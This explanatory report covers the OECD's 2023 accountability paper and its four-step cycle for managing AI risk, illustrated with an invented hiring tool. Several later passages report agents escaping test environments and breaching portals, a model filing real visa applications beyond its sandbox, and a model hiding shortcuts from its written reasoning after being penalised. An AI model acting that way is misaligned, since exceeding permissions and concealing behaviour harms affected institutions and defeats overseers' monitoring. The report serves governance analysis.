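# The OECD's 2023 report "Advancing Accountability in AI" and its four steps for managing AI risk

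## What the report is and where it came from

*Advancing accountability in AI* is a paper on how organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can manage its risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum in which 38 governments compare experience and co-ordinate policy, published it on 23 February 2023. The paper centres on a cycle of four steps (define, assess, treat and govern) for organisations to repeat at every phase of an AI system's life. The OECD drew the steps from older frameworks, chiefly the ISO 31000 risk-management standard, the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the OECD's own guidance on due diligence, the process by which a company finds and deals with harm connected with its business.

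### An analysis without legal force

The 2023 report runs to 69 pages and is number 349 in the OECD Digital Economy Papers, a series of research and policy analysis on digital subjects. It is not binding, unlike a Decision of the OECD Council, which is law for every member that did not abstain. Nor is it a Council Recommendation, which has no legal force but commits governments politically to do their best. When the OECD (2024) reviewed its AI work for the Council, it listed the 2023 report under "analytical work", next to a classification scheme and an online catalogue of tools. A company that ignores the four steps therefore breaks no OECD rule, and any pressure to follow them has to come from laws, standards or contracts with similar requirements.

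According to the OECD's summary, "Advancing Accountability in AI" (2023) aims to show how risk-management frameworks and the AI system lifecycle can together promote trustworthy AI, explore processes and technical attributes that help organisations put the OECD's principles into practice, and identify tools for handling risk at each stage of the lifecycle. The report was part of a programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), which Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs supports. The programme gives policymakers evidence on AI and work, but the four steps are not limited to the workplace.

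### The five principles behind "trustworthy"

"Trustworthy AI" has a fixed meaning here: AI systems that embody the OECD AI Principles. These principles stand in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the Council adopted in May 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. By December 2023 eight countries outside the OECD, among them Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to it alongside the 38 members. Five of the ten principles are policy advice to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. The other five set out values for AI itself. In their current wording they come to this:

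1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as smaller inequalities and healthier natural environments.
2. Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should honour these, along with the rule of law, throughout a system's life and keep safeguards, such as human oversight, against misuse.
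3. Transparency and explainability: AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should give those whom it affects the means to understand its output and those whom it harms the means to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that threatens undue harm.
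5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respect of the other four principles.

An "AI actor" is any organisation or person that plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. "Stakeholder" is a broader term that also includes people who had no role in the system but are affected by it.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Principle 1.5, on accountability, now has three parts. Part (a) is the general duty just given, which the OECD scales to each actor's role, the context and the state of the art. Under part (b), actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse an output and answer questions about it. Under part (c), they should continuously apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle". They should also behave responsibly as businesses,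 co-operating where appropriate with suppliers, users and other stakeholders. The risks named in part (c) are harmful bias, risks to human rights (including safety, security and privacy), and risks to labour and intellectual property rights.

The OECD chose the word "accountability" deliberately. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a page on its AI policy website, it distinguishes accountability from liability and responsibility, while acknowledging that the meanings of all three words vary between languages and cultures. Accountability implies an ethical, moral or other expectation, such as those in codes of conduct, that guides people's actions and lets them explain their reasons. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one next time. Liability means the adverse legal consequences of an action or a failure to act. Responsibility can also carry moral weight, but the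 OECD ties it to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, in either legal or non-legal contexts.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system rejects creditworthy applicants from one district. The bank is accountable if people can expect it to show how it chose and tested the system, and to fix the fault. It is liable if a court can make it pay. A data supplier whose records left out half the district may be causally responsible, whether or not anyone sues.

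The OECD does not always separate accountability from responsibility this sharply. In its 2024 report to the Council, it wrote that organisations should "ensure and be held responsible for" the proper functioning of their systems, which brings responsibility back into the definition of accountability. Principle 1.5 does not name a body that can hold them responsible by demanding an explanation or punishing a poor one. The OECD suggests that actors can demonstrate their accountability by documenting key decisions or by allowing audits "where justified". It also refers to applicable regulation and leaves enforcement to national law.

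### How risk management moved from robustness to accountability

In the OECD's original 2019 text, Principle 1.5, on accountability, was a single sentence. Traceability and the duty of systematic risk management were parts (b) and (c) of Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. The Council moved both to Principle 1.5 on 3 May 2024. When the 2023 report appeared, the principles still placed its main subject, risk management, under robustness, but the OECD was already treating it as a matter of accountability.

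The report had some basis for this in the 2019 wording, which made actors accountable for respecting all "the above principles", including Principle 1.4. In 2024 the OECD gave the Council a fuller reason, which was that its work on accountability had made clear that traceability and risk management apply to all the values-based principles and all phases of the lifecycle. The 2023 report is part of that work, so the revision seems to have brought the standard into line with analysis the OECD had already done.

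The principle that contains the duty to manage risk affects which risks an organisation looks for. Under robustness, the obvious risks are that a system fails, leaks data or injures someone, and the 2019 text listed "privacy, digital security, safety and bias". Under accountability, a risk is anything that could make the system fall short of any of the five principles. The bank's scoring system could be accurate, secure and stable but still fall short of the principles because no applicant can find out why it refused them. The four steps use this broader meaning of risk, because the OECD describes the second step as assessing "risks to trustworthy AI" and doesn't limit these to technical faults.

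The phrase "responsible business conduct" also entered the Principles only in 2024, but the 2023 report had already drawn on the OECD's due diligence guidance for companies. Other changes came too late to influence the report. In November 2023 the Council rewrote the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. The 2024 revision added the concern with misinformation, the safeguards against misuse in Principle 1.2, and the ability to override or retire a harmful system.

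### The lifecycle and who acts in it

Both the duty and the four steps apply "at each phase", so the list of phases decides where the work has to happen. The 2019 Recommendation had a list on two levels, with planning, data and model building bundled into one opening phase. By the time of the 2023 report the OECD had switched to a flat list, which it considered the same in substance but clearer. Caira (2023), in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, a set of slides from July of that year, matched each phase with its typical actors:

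| Phase | Typical actors |
|---|---|
| Plan and design | System operators |
| Collect and process data | Data collectors and processors |
| Build and use the model | Developers and modellers |
| Verify and validate | Developers and modellers |
| Deploy | System integrators |
| Operate and monitor | System operators |
| Use the system, or feel its effects | End-users and other stakeholders |

In the bank example, the bank is the system operator. It decides to use automated credit scores and what to use them for. A data company gathers repayment records, and a software firm's developers train a model on them and test it. An integrator connects the model to the bank's loan software, and the bank then runs the system and monitors its performance. Loan officers use the scores, which affect applicants. The phases can happen in a different order, and they often repeat. For example, if accuracy drops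 during operation, everyone involved may have to go back to the data.

Two overlaps in the table affect accountability. System operators appear in both the first and last phases, so the organisation that sets a system's purpose also has to monitor what happens to it. Developers both build and validate the model, so the people checking the work may be the people who did it. Caira lists the actors that each phase "includes", which allows for an independent tester but does not require one.

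In 2024 the Council changed this list, rewording the building phase to include adapting existing models to specific tasks and making retirement a separate phase. The OECD (2026) kept adaptation in its due diligence guidance for AI, where the phase is called "model building and/or adaptation". Many companies now tune a general-purpose model instead of training one from scratch, and under the older wording they could say that someone else had done the building. The new wording makes clear that they too have a building phase, with risks to manage. The 2026 guidance also covers businesses that the table leaves out, such as chip manufacturers, cloud providers and investors.

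### From five steps to four

Principles and phases still do not tell anyone what to do. When the OECD put questions to the adhering governments in December 2023, some of them named this as their main difficulty: the principles were so general that they were hard to turn into practical measures. The OECD had been working on the problem for some time. Wyckoff (2022), in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, presented slides to a roundtable on AI regulation on 22 March 2022 that announced a risk assessment framework as a next step. It was to draw on work in the EU, the United States and ISO, and to make the various national approaches easier to use together. The slides also contained a first sketch, under the name DAMMA, of five steps for each stage of the lifecycle:

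- Define the principles that matter at that stage, and the stakeholders and actors.
- Assess the risks to those principles, for individuals and for society as a whole.
- Mitigate the risks in proportion to their likelihood and impact.
- Monitor the results by measuring and evaluating them and feeding them back.
- Assure, which means verifying the work, for instance by audit or certification, and communicating it.

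Eleven months later, "Advancing Accountability in AI" set out four steps. It kept "define" and expanded it to include the scope and context of the exercise and the criteria for judging risk. It left "assess" almost unchanged, including the warning that many small risks can add up to a large one. It replaced "mitigate" with the broader term "treat", since an organisation can treat a risk by reducing it, preventing it or ceasing the activity that causes it. "Mitigate" alone tends to suggest that the system will go ahead in some form.

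"Govern" replaced "monitor" and part of "assure". It kept the checking of results and the duty to communicate, and added documentation and consultation. It also added a culture of risk management inside the organisation, which DAMMA had lacked altogether. All five of the old steps dealt with a particular system at a particular stage. "Govern" also covers the organisation that runs the process and the quality of the process itself.

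Verification, the other part of "assure", no longer has its own step. The OECD's summary of the 2023 report lists auditing and certification, along with standards and indicators, among the mechanisms that actors can use to carry out the steps in general. This is more flexible, since an audit can be useful at any point, but it also makes outside checking easier to skip. An organisation can define, assess, treat and govern, as the OECD summarises those steps, without an outsider checking the result.

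In the February 2023 version, an organisation first defines the scope, context and criteria of the exercise, including the principles, stakeholders and actors relevant at each phase. It then assesses the risks to trustworthy AI by identifying and analysing problems for individuals, groups and society, and judging how likely and serious the harm would be. It treats those risks by ceasing, preventing or mitigating adverse impacts, in proportion to the likelihood and scope of each. Throughout, it governs the process by building a culture of risk management, reviewing how the process works, and documenting, communicating and consulting on the results.

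## Defining the system and assessing its risks

To define a system, an organisation writes down its purpose, where it will run, whom it can affect and what result would be unacceptable. It does this before looking for risks, because it cannot judge whether a result is too risky until it has settled what counts as harm, and to whom. The 2023 report draws on a tool suited to this work, the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022). The framework sorts the features of an AI system into five dimensions, each with its own questions, and matches the dimensions to phases of the lifecycle.

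### Five dimensions as a checklist

The right-hand column below applies the five dimensions to an invented example, a tool that a software vendor sells to large employers to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs.

| Dimension | Phase | Main questions | Invented hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and planet | Use and effects | Who uses the system? Whom does it affect, in which rights and parts of life? Can they opt out? | Recruiters use it. Applicants feel the effects and cannot opt out. |
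| Economic context | Plan and design; operate and monitor | In which sector and business function does it run? How critical and how widespread is it? | It serves the personnel department of one employer. Another 49 employers use the same product. |
| Data and input | Collect and process data | Where do the data come from? Do they identify people? Do they represent the population? | It uses applicants' CVs and ten years of hiring records. |
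| AI model | Build; verify and validate | Does the model follow written rules, learn from data, or both? Does it change in use? Can users understand its output? | The vendor trains and updates a statistical model, which gives scores without reasons. |
| Task and output | Deploy | What does the system do, and how much of it without a human? How can anyone evaluate the output? | It ranks CVs and picks a shortlist. Recruiters see only the shortlist. |

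The first two rows are the most useful for telling risky uses from harmless ones. A company could use a similar forecasting algorithm to plan its deliveries and to predict which applicants will do well, but the OECD points out that the consequences for fairness and jobs may differ. It also distinguishes users from the people a system affects. Recruiters can ignore the hiring tool, but applicants, who never use it, cannot avoid it. The OECD calls this degree of choice "optionality". People may be unable to opt out of a system's output, or they may be able to opt out, challenge or correct it, or reverse it afterwards.

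The OECD marked certain criteria for use only where objective and consistent information exists. These include data quality, which covers whether a dataset represents the people on whom the system will be used. For a hiring tool, checking this may be the best way to reveal bias, so an employer that skips it because the vendor has no answer could miss a serious problem.

The answers also change from phase to phase. Before deployment (what the OECD calls "in the lab"), only the rows on data, model and task apply. Once the system is "in the field", all five rows apply, and its users, reach and abilities can change. The organisation therefore needs criteria for each phase and different actors to meet them. The vendor's data staff might have to show that the hiring records represent today's applicants, while its developers show that the model predicts well on CVs that were not used to train it.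 The employer might have to check its actual shortlists every month.

### A criterion is a value judgement

The classification describes a system, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to the OECD, people who sort AI applications into risk levels typically consider how serious and likely the harm is, how many people the application reaches, and how much choice those people have.

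Suppose the employer decides, before any test, that the tool must shortlist every group at a rate of at least 80% of the highest group's rate. This threshold is the "four-fifths rule" from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies would generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method works against a group. The threshold was a rule of thumb, so an employer below it could still defend its method by showing that it was relevant to the job, and an employer above it could still face a challenge.

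Neither statistics nor ethics requires a threshold of 0.80. An employer that chooses it accepts that one group's chances may be up to a fifth lower than another's before anyone has to act. A threshold of 0.90 would protect applicants better, but the employer would have to investigate more tools, some of them harmless. Comparing shortlisting rates is also a choice, because it measures fairness by outcomes across whole groups and leaves out how the tool treats equally qualified people.

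### Harm at three levels

The assess step involves looking for harm at what the OECD calls "individual, aggregate, and societal levels". An individual harm falls on one person, and an aggregate harm is the sum of many individual harms. A societal harm can be understood as damage to something people share, such as an institution or a labour market.

The classification framework has two checklists that help with the search. One covers human rights and democratic values, from freedom of expression to the right to property. The other covers areas of well-being such as health, housing and income, and has a line for how long an effect lasts. The assessor marks each item as "outcome-dependent" or "no impact". Both lists have a single line for aggregate effects on society, so an assessor who relies on them alone may merge two levels that the 2023 report separates. Going through the five OECD AI Principles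 level by level avoids this. For the hiring tool, it might produce the following risks:

| Principle | Individual | Aggregate | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | A good applicant stays out of work longer | Many households lose income | Inequality between groups grows |
| Human rights, fairness and privacy | The tool marks someone down for a trait common in their group | One group gets thousands fewer interviews | Members of that group stop applying |
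| Transparency and explainability | An applicant cannot find out why the tool rejected them | Few applicants can spot or correct errors | The public cannot tell whether hiring is fair |
| Robustness, security and safety | An unusual CV layout lowers a score | One faulty update distorts thousands of scores | Many employers depend on one product |
| Accountability | Employer and vendor each refer a complaint to the other | Complaints go unanswered at many employers | Anti-discrimination law loses force |

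The employer then tests for the fairness risk. Out of 10,000 applicants, the tool shortlists 1,800 of the 6,000 in group A (30%) and 840 of the 4,000 in group B (21%). The ratio is 21/30, or 0.70, which is below the criterion. The nine-point gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 100 applicants, the same gap would be about one standard error, and the ratio would be weak evidence.

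Each member of group B has a chance of an interview that is nine percentage points lower, and nobody can say which rejected applicants would otherwise have got one. The gap is easier to see in aggregate. At group A's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 1,200 people from group B, 360 more than it did. If all 50 employers have the same numbers, the total shortfall is 18,000.

That total counts lost places on shortlists, and one person who applies to several employers can lose several. It also depends on the employers lengthening their shortlists. If each kept to its 2,640 places, equal rates would move 216 of them from group A to group B, or 10,800 across all 50 employers. The aggregate harm is large on either count, but an assessor should state which count they used.

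Assessing risk at the societal level can reveal a harm that the ratio doesn't measure. Suppose someone in group B applies to five of the employers. If each employer decided independently and the applicant had a 21% chance with each, the chance of making at least one shortlist would be 69%. If all five use the same tool with the same cut-off, the same CV gets the same score, and the chance stays at 21%. For a member of group A, the chance falls from 83% to 30%. Comparing the groups doesn't reveal this harm because both are worse off.

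The employer also has to look for a cause. Its old hiring records may include few people from group B, or the model may rely on a proxy, a variable that stands in for group membership. The OECD notes that AI systems can infer group membership from data such as purchasing history and location. The employer could ask the vendor to retrain the model without postcodes and repeat the test. If the gap shrinks, postcodes were contributing to it.

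Last, the employer evaluates the risk against its criteria and concludes that it needs treatment. The harm is almost certain, because the employer has already measured the gap, which will persist as long as the tool and the applicants stay the same. The harm to each person is moderate, but it affects thousands of people who cannot opt out.

### When Principles conflict

The employer could not have run this test without knowing which group each applicant belonged to. If the groups are ethnic, that information is sensitive personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and collecting it puts privacy at risk. But fairness is at risk if the employer doesn't collect it, because the tool can discriminate through proxies without any record of ethnicity. Privacy and fairness both belong to Principle 1.2, and the OECD's Recommendation treats the Principles as complementary without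 ranking them, so the employer cannot use it to settle which should take priority.

The employer can find out how much of the conflict is real. A fairness test needs group totals but not names. Applicants could state their group voluntarily on a separate form, a small team outside recruitment could store the answers under aliases, and recruiters and the vendor could see only the final rates. The OECD borrows a scale from an ISO standard that runs from identified data, through data with reversible or irreversible aliases, to anonymised and aggregated data. The employer can use it to pick the least revealing form that still allows the test.

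Part of the conflict will remain. Applicants who fear discrimination may leave the form blank, which skews the rates. In a group of a dozen people, even totals can identify someone, so the employer may have no safe way to run the test for the groups that most need it. Someone then has to decide what to do, and they should rule out anything illegal, compare how many people each option would harm and how badly, ask applicants what they would prefer, and record the reasons for the decision so that others can dispute them.

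Other conflicts may be smaller than they look. Neural networks are reputed to be more accurate than simpler models but harder to explain, so robustness would conflict with transparency. The employer can test whether this is true for its own vacancies. If a short list of scoring rules picks applicants nearly as well as a neural network, the employer can use the rules and explain its choices with little loss of accuracy.

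### Narrow scopes and late criteria

Each of the 50 employers could do all this correctly and record a loss of 360 places, without seeing that the total across all of them is 18,000. The vendor is best placed to add up the results, but if it sets its scope as "the software" while each employer sets its own as "our vacancies", nobody assesses the total harm. A scope can also start too late in the hiring process. If job adverts hardly reach group B, a test that covers only applicants will miss the people who never applied because they didn't see an advert.

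Even a good checklist does not prevent omissions. The OECD's worked example of a credit-scoring system lists environmental quality and work-life balance among the possible effects on well-being, but leaves out housing and income. Both are on the OECD's checklist, and a refused loan can affect both.

Criteria chosen after the results are known are harder to catch, because each may sound reasonable. Once the employer knows that its ratio is 0.70, it could decide to compare rejection rates instead. These are 70% and 79%, which gives a ratio of 0.89, and the tool passes. The employer could also count only applicants with a forklift licence. Suppose 3,000 people in group A and 1,400 in group B have one, and the tool shortlists only licence holders. It then picks 60% of the licence holders in each group, and the ratio is 1.00.

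The licence comparison might even be the better one if the job requires a licence from the first day, but it is an excuse if the employer trains all its new drivers anyway. The test results cannot show which comparison is right, so the employer should debate the choice before testing and record the date of its decision. The OECD intends the findings of each step to inform the others, so the employer may still learn something that justifies changing the criterion. If it makes a change, it should also publish the result under the old criterion.

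### Models without a fixed context

The define step relies on a system having a context to define. The OECD tested its classification in a June 2021 online survey that drew more than 850 responses, 151 of them complete. Respondents classified specific applications, such as credit scoring, more consistently than less specific ones, such as voice assistants. Their answers about people and economic context were also more consistent than those about technical features, for which they often lacked information.

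A general-purpose model is the hardest kind to classify because it can serve almost any sector. The OECD therefore classified GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for only one use, creative writing, and noted that an application giving medical advice would need different treatment. Its answers for creative writing included low autonomy and no effect on essential services. These answers would not apply to a medical application of the same model.

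The problem can arise even when nobody has decided to build or buy a hiring tool. A recruiter might paste 200 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. The applicants face much the same risks as with a hiring tool, but the chatbot's developer has not defined this use and the employer may not know about it. The work therefore has to be divided. The developer can assess what the model can do, list foreseeable uses and forbid some of them. Whoever applies the model to a particular task has to define that use, with its own stakeholders and criteria, and carry out a new assessment.

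### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

The hiring tool is comparatively easy to assess, because assessors can calculate a rate of harm from thousands of its decisions. New risks from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, have no such record. If assessment requires a likelihood, and any figure for these risks would be a guess, the assessment step seems to fail where people need it most.

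Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé discuss this problem in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog article of 4 December 2026 that gives their own views, not the organisation's. They begin with recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. They argue that risk estimates are unreliable because there is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour after deployment. They distinguish risk, which people assess by likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where people cannot reliably estimate one or both. For example, experts may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks but not how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become.

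The three do not advise waiting, since conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm and AI is already in wide use. They cite OECD figures for the share of firms using AI, which rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. They favour an approach from a guide by three researchers, written with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Under it, policymakers would rely less on predicting harms and more on making society resilient, by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the capacity to adapt.

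The objection is a good argument against a common way of assessing risk, in which a team multiplies likelihood by severity and ranks the results, but much of the assess step is still useful. Suppose the employer replaces its tool with an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants and updates the personnel database. Nobody knows how often the agent will exceed its instructions, but the employer can find out what it could do if it did, such as access 10,000 personal files and send out rejections. What the agent could do depends largely on permissions, which the employer controls, and restricting them limits some of the possible harms, however likely they are.

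The employer can also work with a range of probabilities. If it would refuse to let the agent delete files whether the chance of serious error was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, it doesn't need a better estimate to decide.

These methods work less well for harm that spreads beyond the organisation. If an agent escapes its permissions, the employer can no longer use a list of them to bound the damage, and a developer cannot list in advance what strangers will do with a model's hacking skills. The argument for resilience is strong for such harms, but much of the work falls to governments and other organisations. The employer must still include these harms in its own assessment. Where it has no evidence of likelihood, it should write "unknown", and rank a severe and irreversible harm by severity alone until it has that evidence. Because the OECD ties treatment to likelihood, the employer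 will be tempted to write "low" instead.

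## Treating the risks and governing the process

The employer has measured a ratio of 0.70, which is below its criterion of 0.80. In the treat step, it decides what to do about this harm. In the govern step, which runs alongside the other three, it makes sure that someone carries out the decision, checks whether it worked and can explain it to outsiders.

### Ceasing, preventing and mitigating

Ceasing means stopping the activity that does the harm. Preventing means acting early enough that a harm never happens, and mitigating means making it rarer or less severe. The employer could drop the tool (cease), refuse to use it for office jobs until someone has tested it on those jobs (prevent), or have the vendor retrain it to narrow the gap (mitigate).

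Ceasing to use the tool stops its harm even when nobody knows the cause, but the employer then needs another way to screen CVs. At two minutes each, a recruiter would need 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work, to read 10,000 CVs. Manual shortlists may be no fairer, because the tool learned from ten years of the employer's own hiring decisions, so the employer should calculate the ratio for them too before concluding that the harm has ended. In its 2026 due diligence guidance, the OECD likewise suggests weighing a mitigation measure against the other risks it might create and the benefits of the system.

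The OECD also considers it important to pause development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until the company can manage the risk. It wants companies to meet a high standard before bringing back a harmful model, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders. If no fix is good enough, the company can retire the model. Where a long contract or a public service makes stopping hard, the company should draw up a plan to phase out the activity.

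NIST's list of responses is different: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. Transferring a risk usually means insuring against it or passing it on by contract. Insurance might pay the employer's legal costs, but it wouldn't get any applicant an interview. The OECD's list omits "transfer", which fits the OECD's definition of risk. It calls that definition "outward-facing" because it concerns harm to people, the environment and society. Acceptance is harder to leave out, because some risk will remain unless the employer stops using the tool, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

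### Changing the system or the process around it

The OECD's 2026 guidance credits the 2023 report with a list of measures for generative AI. The technical measures are limits on how many outputs a user can generate, filters for unsafe inputs, detection of AI-generated content, and fixed safe replies to certain requests. The non-technical measures are internal policies, licence terms, training in human and labour rights, and exercises in foreseeing risks. Licence terms are hard to enforce for a model that anyone can download.

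For the hiring tool, technical measures would change the data, the model or its outputs. The vendor could remove postcodes, add more representative records or move the cut-off score. These changes affect every application at almost no extra cost per CV, and the employer can test them on old applications first. But the employer depends on the vendor to make them, and they only work if the diagnosis of the problem is right. For example, removing postcodes will achieve little if the model can infer the same information from the name of an applicant's school.

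Process measures change how people use the model, not the model itself. Recruiters could review some rejections, and the employer could limit the tool to certain vacancies and let applicants appeal. None of this requires access to the model, and a recruiter may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as a CV layout that the software misreads.

Human review can catch wrongly rejected applicants only if someone reads the rejected CVs. The recruiters see only the shortlist, so they could check every CV the tool sends them and never find one of these applicants. Reading all 7,360 rejected CVs would take 245 hours, which defeats the purpose of the tool, but reading the 500 that came closest to the cut-off would take about 17 hours.

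Appeals have a similar weakness. The OECD recommends that people be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to appeal. Few appeals could mean few errors or little awareness, so the employer shouldn't use the number of appeals to measure the harm. (Making good the harm to people whom the tool has already rejected is a separate duty, called remediation.)

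### Proportionality and residual risk

Under the four steps, treatment depends on how likely each harm is and how wide its scope is. In 2026 the OECD also listed as factors the severity of the harm, the company's part in it, and the company's size and operating context. It calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement".

These factors can conflict, since an unfair rejection is as bad for the applicant at an employer with 50 staff as at one with 50,000. The best approach is probably to base how elaborate the paperwork is on the employer's size, and how much harm can remain on likelihood, scope and severity. If a small firm can't afford to test a hiring tool, it can still choose not to use one.

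In the example, the harm is almost certain and affects thousands of people, so an appeals form alone would not be enough. Abandoning the tool permanently would be hard to justify if a less drastic measure meets the criterion, especially as manual shortlists may be no fairer. The employer suspends the tool while the vendor retrains it without postcodes and with more representative records. The employer then tests the new version on old applications before using it again.

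Among the next 10,000 applicants, with the same mix of groups, the tool shortlists 1,080 of the 4,000 in group B, or 27%. Group A's rate is still 30%, so the ratio is 0.90. The shortlist has grown from 2,640 people to 2,880, and the employer should count the extra interviews as part of the cost of treatment.

At group A's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 1,200 people from group B, so there is still a shortfall of 120. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. If all 50 employers had the same result, the total shortfall would be 6,000. The ratio now meets the criterion, but that doesn't settle whether a shortfall of 120 is acceptable. The employer should ask what it would take to reduce it further, and record who accepted the remainder and why. It should also use its process measures, by having a recruiter read the 500 rejected CVs nearest the cut-off and by telling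 applicants how to appeal.

### When the measurement improves and the behaviour doesn't

A treatment can also improve the measurement without reducing the harm. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the treatment by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it had worked. Google used the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

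The same could happen with the hiring tool. The vendor could raise the ratio by adding people from group B to the shortlist almost at random, including some who lack a licence the job requires. Recruiters would then reject them at interview, so the ratio would improve but no more people from group B would be hired. To guard against this, the employer needs at least one measure that the vendor wasn't trying to improve, such as the share of each group that it hires.

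### Who owns the risk

The govern step starts with what the OECD calls a culture of risk management. One way to put this into practice is to name the people responsible. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from the European Commission's digital policy department, interprets a code for developers of general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

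The employer in the example is not that kind of developer, but it could divide the roles the same way. Its board would oversee the risk, and the head of recruitment would own the risk because they decide how to use the tool. A data analyst would monitor the ratio, and an internal auditor would check the work. The auditor shouldn't report to the head of recruitment, who has vacancies to fill and so has a reason to keep the tool running.

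Naming people as responsible for risks achieves little if they have reasons to keep quiet. A recruiter whose bonus depends only on filling vacancies quickly loses money by raising a concern that delays hiring. The OECD suggests including risk-related objectives in staff evaluations, giving staff a way to complain or blow the whistle, and drawing on people from different disciplines. An organisation's culture is still hard to verify from outside. Training records show that the employer told staff what to do, but a past case of a manager delaying a launch because an employee raised a concern would be better evidence.

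### Monitoring, drift and the return to assessment

The OECD describes monitoring and review as a continuous check on risks and on the steps taken to treat them. This is hard to do monthly because the figures are noisy. With 10,000 applicants a year, about 830 arrive each month. Even if the true ratio stayed at 0.90, chance alone would push the measured ratio below 0.80 in roughly one month in seven. If an analyst raised the alarm each time, colleagues would soon stop paying attention, but waiting for the annual figures could mean missing a real decline for months. It would be better to pool several months of data and start looking for causes at a warning level above the criterion, such as 0.85.

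Suppose that over a later 10,000 applicants, group B's rate falls to 23.4% while group A's stays at 30%. The tool shortlists 936 people from group B, the shortfall is 264, and the ratio is 0.78. The ratio's fall from 0.90 is about three times its standard error, so the drift is probably real. The employer can't be sure that the true ratio is below 0.80, but it chose its criterion as a trigger for action, so it shouldn't now require more certainty before acting.

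The team then goes back to the assess step rather than straight to treatment, because the old treatment dealt with a different cause and the vendor has already removed the postcodes. The vendor may have updated the model, or the applicants may have changed. To find out which, the team can run the current applications through the earlier version. If the ratio returns to 0.90, the update is the likely cause. If it stays near 0.78, the applicants have probably changed, and the team may also have to return to the define step. For example, the employer may have opened a warehouse in a region where the old records are a poor guide.

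Applicants are still being rejected in the meantime, so someone needs the authority to act. The OECD recommends writing a response plan before deployment. The plan should cover what triggers a correction, who is on the response team, who makes which decisions, and how binding the plan is. Under a plan like this, the analyst could suspend the tool at 0.78 without waiting for a board meeting.

The employer also has to review the process itself. If an update that nobody at the employer knew about caused the problem, retraining again won't stop it from recurring, but a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates and test them before release might.

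### Records, communication and consultation

The versions can be compared only if someone kept the earlier one and recorded when it changed. The OECD recommends documenting data sources, code, test sets, metrics, thresholds, known limitations and the monitoring strategy. For the hiring tool, the file should also record when the employer chose 0.80 and who accepted the shortfall of 120.

Different people need different parts of this file. Applicants need to know that software ranked them, what the main factors were and how to appeal. The vendor needs every employer's results to calculate the total for all 50 employers. The OECD allows companies to take commercial confidentiality into account but still expects good-faith efforts to communicate. The vendor could publish the total without naming any employer.

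Consultation goes further than communication because it gives people a say before the employer decides. The OECD particularly emphasises consulting workers and trade unions. In this example, however, the people at risk are applicants who were not hired, and a union at the warehouse may not speak for them. The employer would have to find others who can, such as a job-seekers' organisation or one that represents group B.

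Slow communication can delay a government's response to an AI incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government learned of this only in September. Until then, it could not investigate, tell anyone affected or judge for itself how serious the breach was. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

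*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic was testing a model on a mock-up of a US government form. The mock-up did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The department processed none of the applications. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling them.

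Existing reporting rules don't reliably cover such cases. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses a breach by OpenAI agents of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent external investigation. Because an organisation may have no legal duty to report an incident, it should not rely on legal thresholds alone and should decide in advance whom it will inform and how soon.

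### What audits, standards and certificates can show

So far, nearly all the evidence comes from the employer and the vendor. Audits, standards and certification can add to it, and each supports a different claim:

| Mechanism | What it can show | What it leaves open for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
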